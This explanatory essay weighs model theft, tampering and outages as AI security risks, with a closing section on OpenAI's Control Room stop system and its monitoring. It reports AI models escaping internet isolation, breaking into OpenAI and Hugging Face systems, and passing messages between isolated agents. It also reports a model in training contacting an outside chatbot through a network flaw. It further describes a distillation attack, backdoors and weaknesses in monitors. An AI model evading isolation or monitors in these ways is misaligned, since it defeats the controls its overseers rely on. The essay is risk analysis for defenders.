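There seems to be no published survey in which security staff or insurers rank theft, tampering and lost availability for AI systems. The closest substitute is OWASP's 2026 list, which combines practitioners' votes with records of incidents. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the new order. The table shows the entries closest to the three kinds of loss, along with their 2025 positions as reported by the security company Invicti.

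| Entry | Closest property | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive information disclosure | Confidentiality | 2nd | 2nd |
| Data and model poisoning | Integrity | 4th | 5th |
| Unbounded consumption | Mostly availability | 10th | 6th |

Earlier editions of the OWASP LLM Top 10 relied entirely on votes. In 2026, votes made up three-quarters of the score, and because of the incident data, unbounded consumption ranked higher than it would have on votes alone, according to Superblocks' *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*. Practitioners may therefore underestimate the problem. Invicti says the new entry places more emphasis on reasoning models and on requests that use far more of the victim's resources than the attacker's.

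Incident counts can mislead too, because a low count can mean either a small risk or a good defence. Prompt injection, in which hostile text changes what a model does, came first on OWASP's list again. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would not have made the top ten on raw incidents alone. OWASP attributes the low count to security teams working hard to stop these attacks, so that fewer succeed.

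The ranking is weak evidence for comparing the three properties. Sensitive information disclosure is mainly about leaks of personal or business data, and the 2025 entry on unbounded consumption included copying a model. The list also concerns companies that build applications, whose priorities may differ from those of companies that train the underlying models. OWASP ran the exercise itself, and the accounts by Superblocks and Invicti, which both sell software, don't give the number of voters.

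### The case for putting theft first

A developer can't recall stolen model weights. The thief can run the copy on their own machines, where the developer can't monitor its use, block the thief's account or switch the model off. The thief can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, says training a model costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, but retraining it later is relatively inexpensive. A thief therefore avoids most of the expense of developing a model.

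The distillation campaign against ChatGPT, which OpenAI disclosed on September 30, 2026, shows how hard it can be to stop copying in time. The campaign targeted the models' protected reasoning, the internal record of how a model works through a task. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the people behind the campaign copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation and got the model to decrypt it in another. They did not break the encryption itself or get into a database, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*.

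The first activity dates from July 1. On July 24 and 25, OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users, an average of four each, so a limit on messages per account would have made little difference. OpenAI stopped the campaign on July 28. It banned the accounts and fixed the flaw, but it cannot retrieve the reasoning the operators had already collected.

OpenAI said that people working for Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes Kimi, were behind a core part of the campaign, but Johnson notes that OpenAI published no technical evidence for this. The News International reported that OpenAI also warned that copied models might lack safeguards and that rivals could avoid the cost of development. The second concern is partly commercial. The campaign was less serious than a theft of weights, because training a model on copied reasoning produces an imitation that may be worse than the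 original.

One objection to putting theft first is that a stolen model loses its advantage as others catch up. According to Rescorla, the best Chinese models have historically trailed the leading American ones by about six months to a year, and anyone can download the weights of the Chinese models he compares. A thief may therefore gain a lead of only about that long. Such a lead matters a great deal for a company's profits but less for public safety, unless the stolen model can do something dangerous that freely available models cannot, in which case a few months might be long enough for a disaster.

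### The case for putting tampering first

When a service goes down, its users know they need another way to do their work, but a tampered system keeps running and people keep acting on its answers. If someone alters a coding assistant to occasionally insert a security flaw, each customer who trusts it may add that flaw to their own products.

Testing may not reveal the problem if the attacker has planted a backdoor, or hidden trigger. NIST cites research in which backdoors survived both retraining by later users and additional safety training. If the trigger is a phrase that appears in one in a million ordinary requests, a developer who tests the model on 10,000 such requests has about a 1% chance of encountering it.

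One altered model can also affect many organisations, because companies often build their products on a model that someone else trained. Rescorla points out that people who use a hosted model have to trust its provider to give appropriate answers. Running a model on their own machines is somewhat safer, but the model may still behave maliciously if an untrustworthy developer trained it.

In a case from July 2026, AI models themselves made unauthorised changes. During a cybersecurity test at OpenAI, the company's models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). They broke into part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also wrote files to an internal service for distributing software components and used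 it to pass messages between agents that should have been isolated from one another.

On July 4 that service became unstable and stopped. The next day, OpenAI began treating the matter as a security incident. The timing suggests that the outage helped to expose the tampering, although the report doesn't confirm this. An intruder who kept the service stable might have remained hidden for longer.

The case shows that unauthorised changes can happen inside a leading AI company, but it does not show that anyone altered a model's weights or training data. The evidence on backdoors comes mainly from experiments. The absence of backdoors from incident records is not very reassuring, because a successful backdoor goes undetected.

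Attackers may also find useful tampering difficult. To plant a backdoor during training, they need some control over the data, the code or the model. Methods that take less effort, such as planting a false document in a collection that an AI system searches, usually affect fewer questions and are easier to undo.

### The case for giving availability more weight

An outage harms all of a service's users at once. Access Now warns that a business that builds a cloud model into its main processes could lose access through a technical failure or a political decision. If the business has replaced its staff with AI, it may have nobody to take over. The overlapping failures of ChatGPT, Claude and Grok in September 2026 showed that even customers who pay for a second provider can lose both.

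Supporters of this view also question whether outages are reversible, since restoring a service does not undo the harm done while it was down. Researchers found an increase in deaths at hospitals hit by ransomware, and losing an AI system that doctors could not work without could also cause deaths.

Outages also happen regularly, so companies can measure them. A company deciding how much to spend on a backup provider can look up how often its current provider fails. But it has to estimate the chance of something that has rarely or never happened to it when deciding how much to spend on preventing the theft of a leading model.

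Most outages have been short. In late November 2026, OpenAI reported that its services for developers had been available 99.97% of the time and ChatGPT conversations 99.95%. If these figures cover 90 days, conversations were down for about 65 minutes. The figure for ChatGPT as a whole was 99.26%, but it covers 16 components, including image generation and voice. All these figures are averages, and OpenAI notes that availability may differ for individual customers.

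Most people can wait an hour to ask a chatbot a question, so the argument for giving availability more weight is mostly that people may depend more on AI in future, or that outages can be long, like the one that followed the strikes on Amazon's data centres.

### The three losses compared

The table compares theft of a model, tampering with a model or its data, and loss of an AI service. The typical case can differ a lot from the worst case.

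| | Theft | Tampering | Lost availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Can the victim undo it?** | No, since the thief keeps the copy | Yes, with a clean earlier version, but not decisions already made | Usually, but not harm during the outage or files with no copy |
| **Time to detection** | About four weeks to stop the campaign against OpenAI; possibly never | Possibly never for a backdoor | Usually minutes for a full outage; small slowdowns may go unnoticed |
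| **Attacker's skill and cost** | High for well-guarded weights; lower for copying answers | Low for a planted document; high for a leading model's training | Low for a small server; high for a long outage at a large provider |
| **People harmed** | Few at first, possibly many later | Anyone affected by the altered answers | All users at once |
| **Who bears the loss** | The developer, and the public if someone misuses the copy | Users and the people their decisions affect | Users, their customers and the provider |

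Theft looks hardest to reverse, and tampering looks hardest to detect. Lost availability has the widest immediate effect but is usually the easiest to notice and repair. One consideration can outweigh all the others, so adding up the rows would not produce a sensible ranking. For a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, being unable to recall a stolen copy may matter more than everything else in the table. For a model that helps dispatch ambulances and has public weights, theft hardly matters because anyone can already download them.

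A thief needs to succeed only once, but an attacker who wants to keep a service offline has to sustain the attack while engineers try to stop it, unless the attacker can destroy equipment or files. This helps those defending availability, provided that they have enough staff and spare machines.

### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement depends on how easily a customer can switch providers. Rescorla describes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as roughly level in capability, and open models are good enough for many purposes. If a company can switch within minutes, losing one provider is a nuisance.

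But similar test scores don't make two models interchangeable, even apart from the practical difficulties of switching. Access Now reports that OpenAI's announcement that it would retire GPT-4o drew a strong backlash from people who had become attached to the model and found its successors a poor replacement.

Rivals may not have the capacity to serve another provider's customers. In September 2026, OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan to preserve capacity for existing ones (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). The pause affected only one plan, but it suggests that a large provider can have little spare capacity.

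The harm from an outage also depends on whether AI controls anything urgent. A writer can finish a report after a three-hour outage, but the same outage in ambulance dispatch could kill people unless staff can do the work by hand. There is little direct evidence on how many urgent services would stop without AI. The case for protecting availability will become stronger if organisations give AI more urgent work and stop practising how to do that work without it.

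The last major difference is between ordinary and catastrophic losses. Suppose a provider has three serious outages a year, each of which costs its customers $1 million. Suppose also that a theft of its weights would cause $1 billion of harm. The expected annual losses depend on how likely the theft is:

| Chance of theft each year | Expected loss from theft | Expected loss from outages |
|---|---|---|
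| 1% | $10 million | $3 million |
| 0.1% | $1 million | $3 million |

Theft is the larger risk in the first row, and outages are in the second. Nobody has enough data to tell which row is closer to the truth. If 12 companies each went 25 years without a theft, those 300 company-years would only just rule out a theft rate of 1% per company per year with 95% confidence. By then, the companies' defences and the attackers' methods would be very different.

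Someone who worries mainly about catastrophes may put theft or tampering first, even if either is very unlikely, because society could not recover from the worst cases. A hospital manager deciding what to buy this year has good reason to give more weight to outages, which are much more likely. Both priorities can be right because the two people are responsible for different losses.

### Backup copies and theft

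More copies of a model make it easier to recover but also give thieves more targets. Suppose that each copy has a 5% chance of being destroyed in a year and a 1% chance of being stolen, and that what happens to one copy doesn't affect the others:

| Copies | Chance of losing every copy | Chance that a thief gets at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 2% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 3% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 4.9% |

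A second copy of a model removes almost all the risk of permanent loss. A third adds as much risk of theft as the second did, with far less benefit, so a company with a secret and potentially dangerous model might keep just one or two well-protected backups.

In practice, the copies can be lost together. If one administrator's account can delete them all, five copies are barely safer than one. *Securing AI Model Weights* recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems. This reduces the risk of theft, but if those systems are in one building, a fire or a missile could destroy every copy.

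A company can reduce the conflict by encrypting its backup and storing the key somewhere else, so that a thief who takes only the backup gets nothing useful. The company needs more than one copy of the key in case it loses one, and each copy is another target. But a key is much easier to protect than a model hundreds of gigabytes in size, because it fits on a small device in a safe.

A developer that serves a model from ten data centres also has to put the weights in all ten, and the servers have to decrypt them to run the model. Storing one more encrypted copy in a vault adds little to the risk of theft. It is harder to decide whether to open an eleventh data centre with weaker security to make the service faster or more reliable.

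### A system that stops when in doubt

OpenAI has built a central system, Control Room, that can stop its models during research. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes the company's wider approach. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI relies mainly on isolating and monitoring its models during research, because it does not think training them to behave well is enough to prevent harm.

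Control Room tracks every research job that uses a model. If a monitor or a staff member decides to stop a job, the system marks it as stopped. The next time the job asks for output from a model, the serving software checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request. Output stops within 35 seconds of the decision, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. The delay exists because the serving software temporarily stores earlier permissions, and OpenAI is working to shorten it.

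For frontier models, the system also "fails closed". 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains that if Control Room breaks down, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the serving software refuses all requests until Control Room is working again. An intruder therefore can't let a dangerous model run freely by disabling the stop system.

But this protection makes the models easier to halt. An attacker who could crash Control Room would stop all of OpenAI's frontier research without touching a model or its data. Ordinary faults have the same effect. If the research servers work 99.5% of the time and the stop system works 99.9% of the time, both work at the same time only about 99.4% of the time. OpenAI would then lose nearly nine hours of research a year because of the stop system, even if nobody attacked it.

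A system that "fails open" keeps running when its safety control breaks, while one that "fails closed" stops. Failing open is better for availability, but an attacker could disable the control and then the model's safeguards. Failing closed makes sense for unreleased models, because the company mostly loses time and money when they halt. It would be harder to justify for a model that doctors need in an emergency. OpenAI's public services have separate arrangements for taking models offline, so a failure of Control Room should not by itself stop ChatGPT.

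The time taken to decide can matter far more than the 35 seconds. On September 20, 2026, a model in training used a flaw in OpenAI's network settings to send a question to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but OpenAI did not stop the job for about two and a half hours. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

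OpenAI staff also stop a process if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. In the September case, this limit would have ended the job about two hours sooner. But the rule gives attackers another way to halt jobs. If staff can check 20 alerts in half an hour and an attacker or a faulty monitor produces 100, the company has to stop up to 80 jobs that may be harmless.

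More reviewers and better monitors would reduce that risk. Running several copies of the stop system would help with ordinary breakdowns, though a shared software bug could still disable them all. For urgent services, the operator needs a fallback that is safer than refusing requests, such as an earlier version of the model that it has already checked, or staff who still know how to do the work.
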